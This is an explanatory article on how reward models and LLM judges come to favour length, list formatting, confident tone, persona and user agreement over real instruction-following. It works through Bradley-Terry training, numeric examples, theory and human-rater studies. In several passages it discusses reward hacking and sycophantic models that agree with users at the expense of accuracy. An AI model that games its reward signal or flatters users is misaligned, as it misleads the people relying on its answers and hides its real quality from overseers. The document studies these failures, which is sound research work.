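# How reward models and AI judges reward length, style and persona instead of instruction-following

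## How learned evaluators are trained and what they are meant to reward

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model that scores or compares a language model's answers. Chatbot developers use learned evaluators during training, where the scores determine which answers become more likely, and afterwards to rank finished models. People could do both jobs in principle, but a training run needs far more judgements than a team can supply. So developers collect a limited number of human judgements, train a model on them, and use that model instead.

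*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) surveys work on reward models and evaluation metrics. It lists findings that learned evaluators favour long and confident-sounding answers, put style above content, and can change their verdict with the order in which the answers appear. Developers mostly want an answer to do what the user's instruction asked. Whether an evaluator rewards that, or only features that tend to accompany it, depends on how it arrives at its scores.

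### From comparisons to a training signal

Early attempts to train text generators on a score used simple formulas. In the 2010s, as Gehrmann recounts, researchers rewarded translation and summarisation systems for sharing words with a reference text, and the systems learned to produce clumsy text that scored well. This is called reward hacking, where the score rises without any improvement in what it is meant to measure. Learning from human comparisons came out of work on games and robotics in 2017, and researchers applied it to summarisation in 2020. OpenAI then applied it to many kinds of instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT.

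OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers that researchers used to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same instruction and a label showing which one the person preferred. The dataset for this step covered about 33,000 prompts.

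From the pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which takes in an instruction and an answer and puts out one number. They built it from a language model by removing the final layer, the part that picks the next word, and training what remained to output a score. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to instruction $x$, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

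$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If a reward model gives one answer 2.0 and the other 1.0, the logistic function σ turns the difference of 1 into 0.73, a predicted 73% probability that a person would choose the first answer. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's recorded choice. If the person chose the first answer, the penalty is 0.31. If they chose the second, it is 1.31, and the training step adjusts the two scores to make that choice more probable.

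Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, because only the difference between scores counts, so a single score has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences, and the resulting model as a proxy rather than a measuring device.

Once fitted, the reward model can score answers that no person has read. In the last stage of InstructGPT's training, the policy (the language model that writes the answers) responded to about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the policy towards responses with higher scores. Developers can also leave the policy unchanged, generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods,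 explains a third approach, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. With DPO, the policy learns any bias in the labels directly from the pairs.

A preference label records only which answer won. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the training objective contains nothing about which qualities decided the choice or how much each one mattered. The reward model has to infer this from regularities across many pairs. OpenAI's contractors did collect some of the missing information. Besides rating overall quality from 1 to 7, they marked whether an answer failed to follow the instruction and whether it satisfied a constraint stated in the instruction. But the formula used to train the reward model took into account only which answer was preferred and which was rejected.

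The labels were noisy too. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. They had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted, as OpenAI's researchers acknowledged.

### LLM judges, rubrics and automatic checks

The other common kind of learned evaluator, the LLM judge, needs no training of its own. It is a general language model prompted to grade an answer or pick the better of two. *IRPM* (2026) reproduces a typical prompt, which lists instruction-following first among the criteria, ahead of accuracy, completeness, clarity and safety. The prompt later includes an instruction not to let length bias the judgement, but this does not guarantee that the judge will follow it.

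Developers used to train with reward models and evaluate with LLM judges, but by 2026 this division had partly broken down. Some developers still use classic reward models. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA took an open 72-billion-parameter model, added a layer that outputs a score, and fitted it to human preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models and had the policy itself grade answers to hard-to-check tasks, with training that improves its grading and writing together. Developers also still use LLM judges to compare finished models, adding up the verdicts into win rates. Public leaderboards often use human votes for this instead. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies the Bradley-Terry formula to votes from a French chatbot arena, giving each chatbot a rating rather than scoring each answer.

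DeepSeek's graders work from rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, often written for a single prompt. In the simplest version, which *RubricArmor* (2026) uses, a language model marks each criterion as passed or failed, and the reward is the fraction passed. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the general form, a weighted sum of the scores on the criteria. Rubrics suit instruction-following well because an instruction is often a list of demands. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on prompts from a collection of 402, each with about seven expert-curated yes/no criteria.

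A rubric makes the standard explicit, but a model still applies it. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model with five different judges and found that the choice of judge alone made the results vary substantially. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term and random noise. Using a rubric does not by itself eliminate the bias term.

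Some tasks don't need a learned evaluator. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against test cases, and DeepSeek uses such checks wherever a task allows them. A program can also check some instructions, such as a request for exactly one sentence. But counting sentences doesn't show whether the response answers the question, and no simple program can grade how well a response follows an instruction to talk like a pirate.

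### What the instruction changes

The target behaviour is what the evaluator should reward, here following the instruction. A correlated feature is a property of answers that tends to occur with the target behaviour in the training data. Length is the standard example, because a thorough answer takes more words than a lazy one. A spurious feature is a correlated feature that doesn't improve the answer to a given instruction when the target behaviour is held fixed.

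An evaluator that gives longer answers higher scores on average may be working as intended if those answers are better. For questions with a correct answer, *One Bias After Another* (2026) requires only that length make no difference to the reward when correctness stays the same.

The best answer to a question depends on the instructions that come with it. For example, the question of why the sea has tides could have three answers. The first is a plain 300-word explanation that covers the Moon, the Sun, the Earth's rotation and why some tides are higher than others. The second is a single sentence: tides rise and fall mainly because the Moon's gravity stretches the oceans and the Earth turns beneath the bulges. The third is a few lines of pirate speech ("Arr, 'tis the Moon, matey") that get the physics right.

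| Instruction | Length | Pirate voice |
|---|---|---|
| "Explain in detail" | Goes with the target, since detail takes words | Spurious |
| "Answer in one sentence" | Brevity is the target, and more length breaks the instruction | Spurious |
| "Answer as a pirate" | Spurious: more words make nobody more of a pirate | The target |

The pirate voice is a persona, meaning the speaker an answer seems to come from, including its tone, stance, stated identity and manner of talking. It would count as a correlated feature only in a training set with many role-play requests, where answers in character mostly won. An evaluator fitted to such data might then give extra credit for a colourful voice in an answer to a plain question about tides. Even in the top left cell of the table, where the user asked for detail, an evaluator should not reward padding, which adds length without adding detail. *Flattery,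 Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a one-line answer about the benefits of exercise, expanded to several times its length mostly by swapping plain words for heavier ones.

No list of spurious features holds for every instruction. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias, but acknowledges among its limitations that users sometimes explicitly ask for longer, more detailed answers, and that it is still an open question whether human preference should be uncorrelated with length.

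The example also shows why a score that depends on the answer alone cannot measure instruction-following. Such a score ranks the three answers in the same order whatever the user asked for. But the 300-word answer should rank above the single sentence when the instruction is "Explain in detail" and below it when the instruction is "Answer in one sentence". Whether an answer follows an instruction depends on both texts, so a larger model or more data would not help if the score still depended only on the answer.

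Reward models take the instruction as input, but training may never force the score to depend on it. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RRM* that both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt and are normally on topic, so a model can often pick the winner without using the prompt. They note that if 80% of the winning answers in a dataset are the longer ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words. Researchers can measure the prompt-free reward, which is the part of the score that comes from the answer alone.

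*RRM* divides the causes of a preference into a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and the answers together, and context-free artifacts, which depend only on the answers. It classifies length, bold type, bullet points and stock openings as artifacts. The division is useful, but this classification is too hasty. One can count an answer's words without looking at the prompt, but whether that length is appropriate depends entirely on the prompt. When the prompt says "answer in one sentence", length is part of the contextual signal.

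### Three ways for the wrong answer to win

Suppose a user asks for one sentence on the tides, and the evaluator scores a 300-word explanation higher than a one-sentence answer. At least three different faults could cause this.

The evaluator may not detect that the answer broke the instruction. It then gives the long explanation the same score whether or not the prompt includes the words "in one sentence". This can easily happen when few preferences in the training data depended on such a limit, because the reward model was rarely penalized for ignoring it. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a similar problem in which the reward model may learn coarse preferences about format and miss subtler distinctions if every rejected answer in the data is obviously bad.

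An evaluator can also detect the violation but give it too little weight. If a reward model adds 1 point for keeping to the limit and 1 point for every hundred words, the single sentence earns about 1 point and the long explanation earns 3. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model then predicts that 88% of people would prefer the long explanation, even though it breaks the limit they set. Rubrics can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a rubric for this prompt has five equally weighted criteria: one sentence only, mentions the Moon, mentions the Sun, mentions the Earth's rotation, and explains why some tides run higher. The long explanation passes four and scores 0.8, while the single sentence passes three and scores 0.6. Each mark is correct, but the rubric counts the instruction as one item among five when it was a condition on the whole answer.

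Comparing two answers of equal length, only one of which follows the instruction, separates these two faults. The evaluator with the weighting problem still picks the right answer, while the one that cannot detect the violation picks at random unless some other feature influences its choice.

The remaining possibility is that the labelers themselves rewarded the feature. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeler may prefer a longer answer because it appears more helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for such preferences in 2,500 examples from the training data of several widely used reward models. When only one of the two answers had list formatting, labelers chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The formatted answers may also have had better content, so these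 counts do not establish that labelers chose them because of the lists. They do show that a reward model could learn from this data to favour lists.

Biased labels are harder to catch than the other two faults because the usual test misses them. Developers test a reward model on preference pairs kept out of training, but if the same labelers judged those pairs, a model that has learned their preference for length will still score well. The faults can also combine. A reward model that gives too little weight to a one-sentence limit may have reproduced the trade-off its labelers made, so that its weights fit the labels even though they undervalue the instruction. To find this out, developers have to examine the labelers' choices as well as the model's scores.

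## Theory: why features that accompany good answers get rewarded

If labelers prefer long answers, a reward model trained on their choices will prefer them too. A reward model can learn to prefer long answers even if labelers always choose the answer that follows the instruction better. The labels don't record why an answer won, so training moves the model towards whatever predicts the winners, and some predictors are much easier to learn than others.

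Length is one of the easy features for a reward model to learn. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that, because a reward model starts out as a language model, its score can pick up irrelevant signals that the language model's internal representation already encodes. Checking a one-sentence limit takes more work, because the reward model has to find the limit in the prompt, count the sentences in the answer and compare the two.

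The reward model can also often identify the preferred answer without using the prompt, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues noted in *RRM*. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a further reason in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*: there are vastly more possible answers than preference pairs, so different pairs typically contain different answers, and a model can learn which answer won in each pair from the answers alone.

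### A worked example with faultless labels

Suppose a reward model has only two cues for comparing answers, their length and its own check of which one follows the instruction better. In every training pair, the preferred answer is the one that follows the instruction better. That answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. The check picks it 70% of the time, independently of length.

The score adds one weight if the answer is the longer of the two and another if the check favours it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the weights that minimise the training penalty are the log-odds that each cue is right:

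$$w_{\text{length}} = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39, \qquad w_{\text{check}} = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

We can check this on the pairs where both cues favour the same answer. Both cues are right in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of all pairs and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so when they agree, they are right 56 times out of 62, or 90% of the time. The formula also gives σ(1.39 + 0.85) = 0.90.

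| Better follower is | Check favours | Share of pairs | Better follower's lead in score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Better follower | 56% | +2.23 | Right |
| Longer | Worse follower | 24% | +0.54 | Right |
| Shorter | Better follower | 14% | −0.54 | Wrong |
| Shorter | Worse follower | 6% | −2.23 | Wrong |

This reward model always scores the longer answer higher, even when the check favors the shorter one. Its accuracy is 80%, the same as it would get by counting words, and the check changes only the gap between the two scores.

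The training worked as intended, since on pairs like these the longer answer is the best guess, ten percentage points more accurate than the check alone. But on other pairs, the longer answer may be better only half the time. The reward model is then right 50% of the time, while the check alone would still be right 70% of the time. On prompts that ask for brevity, where the longer answer might be better in only 20% of pairs, the reward model's accuracy would drop to 20%.

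The weight on length also grows faster at first. When training begins, both weights are zero, and the gradient on each is proportional to how much more often its cue is right than wrong, which is 0.6 for length and 0.4 for the check. Once length has its full weight, most pairs are already ranked correctly, so there is less error left for the check to correct, and the gradient on the check's weight is 36% smaller than at the start.

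In the example, the check still reaches its full weight because it was there from the beginning, but a real reward model has to develop its check during training. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on an effect called gradient starvation, in which networks trained as ordinary classifiers fit the easy features first and the harder ones then receive too little training signal. If the same happens in a reward model, its check could end up worse than 70%.

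### More data and other changes

More pairs of the same kind make the estimates of the two weights more precise, but they still converge on 1.39 and 0.85. A small dataset is slightly more likely to avoid the problem, because chance variation would give the check the larger weight roughly one time in twenty with 100 pairs and practically never with 10,000.

Cleaner labels cannot help either, because the labels in the example are already perfect. Effective changes alter how well one cue predicts the winner relative to the other.

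| Change | Weight on length | Weight on check | Accuracy when length is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.85 | 50% |
| 100 times as many pairs of the same kind | 1.39 | 0.85 | 50% |
| Add pairs with answers of equal length | 1.39 | 0.85 | 50% |
| Improve the check from 70% to 85% | 1.39 | 1.73 | 85% |
| Double the data with pairs where the longer answer wins half the time | 0.62 | 0.85 | 70% |

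The row on equal-length pairs shows no change in the weight on length because those pairs contain no information about length. To lower the weight, developers have to add pairs whose answers differ in length and in which the shorter one wins often enough. In this example, the longer answer's overall win rate has to fall below 70%, the accuracy of the check. If developers add pairs in which it wins half the time, those pairs have to make up more than a third of the dataset.

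A larger model helps only if it has a better check. In the last two rows, length still has a positive weight. That weight is now too small to decide a conflict on its own, but it could do so again if another spurious feature, such as a confident tone, favored the same answer.

### Mean differences and correlation

Moya and colleagues make a more general version of this argument. They analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO) for a log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of an answer is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of fixed features. Under that assumption, DPO becomes logistic regression on the difference in features between the preferred and rejected answers, as does training a Bradley-Terry reward model on fixed features. They divide the features into core ones, which make an answer better, and spurious ones, which they assume don't influence people's choices.

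Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ be the average differences between winner and loser in a core and a spurious feature. Let $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ be the averages of the squared differences, and $\Sigma_{cs}$ the average of their product, which measures how far the two features go together. If all score gaps are small, one can replace the logistic function with a straight line and solve for the weights exactly. With one feature of each kind, the weight on the spurious feature is

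$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2},$$

where $\beta$ is a DPO setting that controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point.

Under the formula, a spurious feature can gain weight in two ways. The first is mean bias, where winners have more of the feature than losers on average. The second is correlation between the spurious and core features, which the paper calls leakage. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) stress in *Selective Tie Learning* that both depend only on the distribution the pairs come from, so a larger sample from that distribution does not remove them.

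With the numbers from the worked example and $\beta = 1$, $\mu_s$ is 0.6, $\mu_c$ is 0.4 and $\Sigma_{cs}$ is 0.24. The formula gives a weight of 1.07 on length and 0.54 on the check. Both are lower than the exact values, 1.39 and 0.85, because the score gaps in the example are not small, but length still gets the larger weight.

The two routes can also work against each other. In this calculation, mean bias adds 1.27 to the weight on length, and the correlation with the check subtracts 0.20. If winners and losers were equally long on average and the other numbers stayed the same, the weight would be −0.20, a mild bias against long answers. So when length and the core feature are positively correlated, as they usually are, a bias in favour of length has to come from winners being longer on average.

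Under the theorem, mean bias or correlation "generically" produces a nonzero spurious weight, meaning always, unless the two terms cancel exactly. They cancel in one important case, when people choose at random with exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities, based only on core features, and the reward model measures those features without error. Logistic regression on enough data then recovers the true weights, and the weight on length is zero however strongly length correlates with quality. In the worked example, length gets weight because the check is often wrong and length supplies information about the winner that the check misses. The weight on length therefore depends on how well the reward model can recognise instruction-following as well as on how strongly length correlates with it.

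In the linear approximation, the expected loss of performance depends on the weight on the spurious feature multiplied by the change in $\mu_s$ between training and use, so relying on length does not reduce expected performance if winners are longer by the same amount in both. Moya and colleagues split the loss of performance in use into an estimation error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and an error due to the shift, which remains even with unlimited data.

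The researchers tested this on models that don't meet the assumptions. They trained a small neural network on artificial data in which spurious features went along with quality, then tested it on pairs where that relationship was reversed. According to *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, accuracy on the reversed pairs stayed at around 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the network was relying mainly on the spurious features.

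In the other test, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby did not, but they correlated with quality at 0.99 in the training data. The trained model chose correctly in 92% of new pairs with the same correlation, 74% when the researchers removed the correlation and 64% when they reversed it. Length in real preference data probably correlates with quality far less strongly, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. As a remedy, the researchers propose adding pairs of equally good answers with random labels.

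All of this assumes that labelers are indifferent to the spurious features. A commenter on the post described a worse case, where people label by what looks good at a quick glance. Looking good is then the best available predictor of the labels, so the model puts nearly all its weight on it. A better check solved the problem in the worked example, but it wouldn't here, because the labels themselves depend on appearance.

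### When the choices cannot settle what people reward

In the worked example, the shorter answer wins in one pair out of five, and those pairs are evidence against judging by length alone. Without them, the longer answer would win every time, and a reward function for following instructions, one for length, and any positive mixture of the two would all order every pair correctly. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that different explanations fit the data equally well and collecting more data of the same kind would not show which is right.

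Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, mostly with simulated robots. They call it causal confusion when a learned reward responds to a feature that merely accompanies what people value. Rewards in their experiments could predict held-out preferences well and still produce poor behaviour once a policy optimised them. This depends on the held-out pairs having the same correlations as the training pairs, which they normally do when developers set aside part of a preference dataset for testing. Irrelevant features that varied with the relevant ones made the problem worse, as did noisy labels and missing information about the situation.

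Another obstacle is that people's choices may depend on something outside the data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. It can include who the labeler was, what they were trying to do and how carefully they read. A reward model without this information has to fit one score to choices made by different standards.

This can favour a long answer even when most labelers enforce the instruction. Suppose the prompt asks for one sentence, and the answers are a single sentence, a 300-word explanation and a padded version of that explanation. 55% of labelers enforce the limit and rank the single sentence first, the explanation second and the padded version last. The other 45% ignore it and rank the explanation first, the padded version second and the single sentence last.

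In a direct comparison, 55% of people prefer the single sentence to the explanation. But a Bradley-Terry model with one score per answer, fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons, scores the explanation 0.53 higher than the single sentence. That difference predicts that 63% of people prefer the explanation, when only 45% do. This happens because the explanation beats the padded version every time, while the single sentence beats it only 55% of the time, so the explanation has more wins overall.

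Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that ordinary preference learning in effect ranks answers by how often each would beat the alternatives, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. This result assumes that the reward model has no information about which labeler made each choice and that the alternatives appear in a fixed mix. The same labelers could produce the opposite ranking if the dataset contained a different mix of answers.

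*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt and its answer as the product of hidden variables, some spurious and some not. It gives two sets of conditions under which the non-spurious variables can be recovered.

One result applies when developers can measure the spurious attribute, for example by counting words. It assumes that the function turning hidden variables into text is reversible, so no information is lost. It also assumes that the attribute influences the spurious variables strongly enough that the probability of any event involving them differs between at least two values of the attribute. A method can then recover all the information in the remaining variables and none from the spurious ones, though possibly in different coordinates.

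The theorem counts a variable as non-spurious only if it is statistically independent of the measured attribute. If better answers tend to be longer, instruction-following correlates with length and does not qualify. For a prompt such as "Explain in detail", the method could therefore remove the detail along with the padding.

Yang and colleagues similarly define a robust reward as one that is independent of the non-causal factors. Even a perfect evaluator would fail this condition across the whole dataset in the worked example, because it would rightly give longer answers higher scores on average. Their verbal explanation is easier to defend because it holds the quality of a solution fixed, as *One Bias After Another* does.

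The other result in Ng and colleagues uses differences between labelers, so it doesn't require measuring the spurious attribute. If one labeler cares about instruction-following and length, and another cares about instruction-following and a confident tone, they share only instruction-following. The theorem assumes that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of the hidden variables plus noise, and that the weights and the variables both vary enough. It also assumes that every labeler cares about all the non-spurious variables and that no spurious variable matters to every labeler.

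That last condition is hard to meet for length. If every labeler likes longer answers at least a little, the data can't be used to distinguish length from a real component of quality, as the researchers acknowledge. Developers would also need to record which labeler made each choice. The paper's experiments cover only the case with a measured attribute, so it is unclear how well the labeler-based method would work in practice.

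### The part of the score that ignores the prompt

The split proposed by Mao and colleagues is easier to apply to an existing reward model, because it doesn't require a list of spurious features. They write the score as the sum of a prompt-related and a prompt-free part:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{related}}(x,y) + r_{\text{free}}(y).$$

In the worked example length belongs to the prompt-free part and the check to the prompt-related part.

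A simple test gives a rough idea of how much a reward model's score depends on the prompt and how much on the answer alone. Mao and colleagues took QRM-Llama3-8B, a publicly available reward model, and pairs of answers from two of its training datasets. They replaced each prompt with other, randomly chosen prompts and recomputed the gap in score between the two answers. The gaps stayed centred on their original values, even though the answers no longer matched the prompts.

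The test would give a less extreme result in the worked example. The winner's average lead is 1.17 with the right prompt. With a random prompt, the check would favour either answer equally often, so the average lead would fall to the 0.83 that is due to length, about 70% of the original.

Mao and colleagues explain why averaging an answer's score over many prompts can be a misleading way to calculate its prompt-free reward. Suppose answer A scores 20 points above answer B under one prompt in ten and 1 point below it under the other nine. A is then 1.1 points ahead on average, even though the reward model scores B higher under nine prompts in ten.

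Their definition therefore converts the score gap for each prompt into the predicted probability that A beats B, then averages these probabilities over the prompts that could plausibly have led to the two answers. In the example, the average gives A a 34% chance, which reflects the usual preference for B. A criterion from information theory separates the prompt-related part from the prompt-free part without training another model.

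They tested the method on toy datasets, one with a built-in length bias and another with adversarial prompts. The prompt-free gap reflected the reward model's bias for features of the answer alone, while the prompt-related gap contained the preference information that generalised to new cases. They then used the prompt-free gap to decide which pairs to prioritise in training.

However, a good reward model should have some prompt-free reward, because grammatical sentences and true statements are better than garbled and false ones under almost any prompt. A gap between two answers' scores that remains when the prompt changes may therefore partly reflect real quality rather than spurious features. Random prompts also leave both answers off topic, which rarely happens in the reward model's training data, so its scores in these cases may not predict its scores for on-topic answers.

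The split can also miss biases that depend on the prompt, such as sycophancy, where an answer agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. An evaluator that rewards agreement will score the same answer high after one prompt and low after another, so this bias ends up in the prompt-related part. The method is better suited to length, formatting and a fixed persona, such as a cheerful tone that earns credit regardless of the request.

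### What the theory leaves open

These results show how an evaluator can come to reward the wrong feature, even with perfect labels and unlimited data, but not how much any particular evaluator does so. In the worked example, that amount depends on how often the feature accompanies the winner, how accurate the evaluator's check is, and how much the pairs in actual use differ from those in training. Developers can estimate the first from the training data, but the accuracy of the check varies by model.

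The label counts from Bharadwaj and colleagues give an idea of the possible range of weights. In the worked example, their 65.5% for list formatting would correspond to a weight of 0.64, and their 54.4% for technical jargon to 0.18. Neither alone would outweigh a check that is right 70% of the time and has a weight of 0.85, but together they would come to 0.82 and nearly cancel it. However, real features overlap, since answers with lists also tend to be longer, so adding their weights would count some evidence twice.

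Researchers also cannot read these weights off a neural network, which has no separate parameter for length or tone. *Selective Tie Learning* calculates a log-linear model's reliance on spurious features exactly, but for neural networks it has to estimate that reliance from the score gaps on pairs built to differ only in those features.

The theory explains less about LLM judges. A reward model is fitted to a known set of preference pairs that researchers can inspect, whereas a judge's preferences may come from any part of its training. A judge could have learned to favor length in the way described here if its developers trained it on human preferences, but the formulas do not predict how strongly it would favor it.

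## What human raters choose: preference records and annotation experiments

Unlike the labelers in the worked example, real labelers don't always choose the answer that follows the instruction better. Researchers find out what else they reward by analyzing preference records and running annotation experiments.

One method is to reanalyze choices people have already made. Researchers code how each pair of answers differs on a list of features. For confidence, the code might be +1 if the first answer is more confident, −1 if the second is, and 0 if there is no difference. A logistic regression then predicts the choices from these codes. The weight on confidence estimates how much being more confident helps an answer when the other listed features are equal. This estimate can be wrong if the list omits something important. If nobody coded accuracy, and the confident answers were also more accurate,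 the weight on confidence would include some of the effect of accuracy.

The other way is to run an experiment. Researchers have a model write answers in different tones, show them to raters who don't know the tone was varied, and compare the ratings. The risk is that changing the tone may change the content too.

### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had two groups of crowdworkers assess 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by language models. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The other checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, including failure to meet a format or length requirement in the prompt. In a regression of the overall scores on these errors, refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight.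 Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt had much smaller weights.

Hosking and colleagues also showed raters some answers written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence their specific judgements. If so, asking people to rate accuracy separately from quality does not fully separate the two.

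For the experiment, the researchers generated 1,500 more answers with hidden instructions about tone. They told the model to write persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well (assertive), to sound defensive and unsure (cautious), or to use very simple or very technical language. Crowdworkers were told in their guidelines to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

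| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported about half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, and less than a tenth as many in the assertive ones. Technical language made little difference to their reports of factual errors.

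The researchers' own figures are rough, because 300 answers across five conditions is only about 60 per condition, and each rate in the right-hand column is based on at most about 15 errors. The cautious answers may have contained fewer errors simply because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Still, the crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, even though the researchers found about twice as many errors there as in the cautious ones.

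Crowdworkers also gave the cautious answers the lowest overall scores, but this is weaker evidence that they prefer confidence, because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about it and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater would be right to mark that answer down. The error rates in the table exclude refusals, which removes the most obvious form of this problem.

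The models in the study, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, are long out of date. But the raters were people, and newer models don't make it easier for people to spot a confident mistake.

### Agreeing with the user

Agreement is harder to study than confidence because it is often the right response. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

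Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, though an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. People also tended to choose the more truthful answer. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. That change corresponds to a weight of 0.24 in the earlier worked example, where the check on instruction-following had a weight of 0.85.

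The feature was also broader than sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's preferences, biases and beliefs, so a meatless recipe for a user who mentioned being vegetarian would count as agreement, even though it is also what the user asked for.

Sharma and colleagues then tested directly whether people prefer flattering falsehoods. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Five crowdworkers judged each pair of answers without looking anything up. One answer explained why the user was wrong, and the other argued that the user was right. To make the false answers as convincing as possible, the researchers instructed a model to deceive, generated 4,096 versions of each answer and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception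 was hard to recognise as false.

The researchers gave the same pairs to the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It also usually preferred the explained correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. When the correction was a bare sentence such as "I don't think that's right", the reward model chose the sycophantic answer 95% of the time. The 95% figure is less informative because a preference for detail could explain it, since the sycophantic answer was a full paragraph and the correction was one sentence that gave no reasons.

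The human result is also stronger evidence of persuasion than of flattery. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so the false answers did not flatter them. They were persuaded by a bad argument in an area where they weren't experts. The researchers acknowledge that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. These would tend to end up in the hardest group, because the researchers measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each statement being true.

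Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) later separated justified agreement from sycophancy in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and to rate how far each answer agreed with it. They applied this to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public site where users vote between answers from two chatbots. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. Each gap in the last two columns is the share of pairs where people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share where they preferred the less agreeable one.

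| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, this preference was much stronger when the user made a valid factual claim than when the user made an invalid moral claim. So some of the reward for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found in that dataset probably went to answers that agreed with users who were right.

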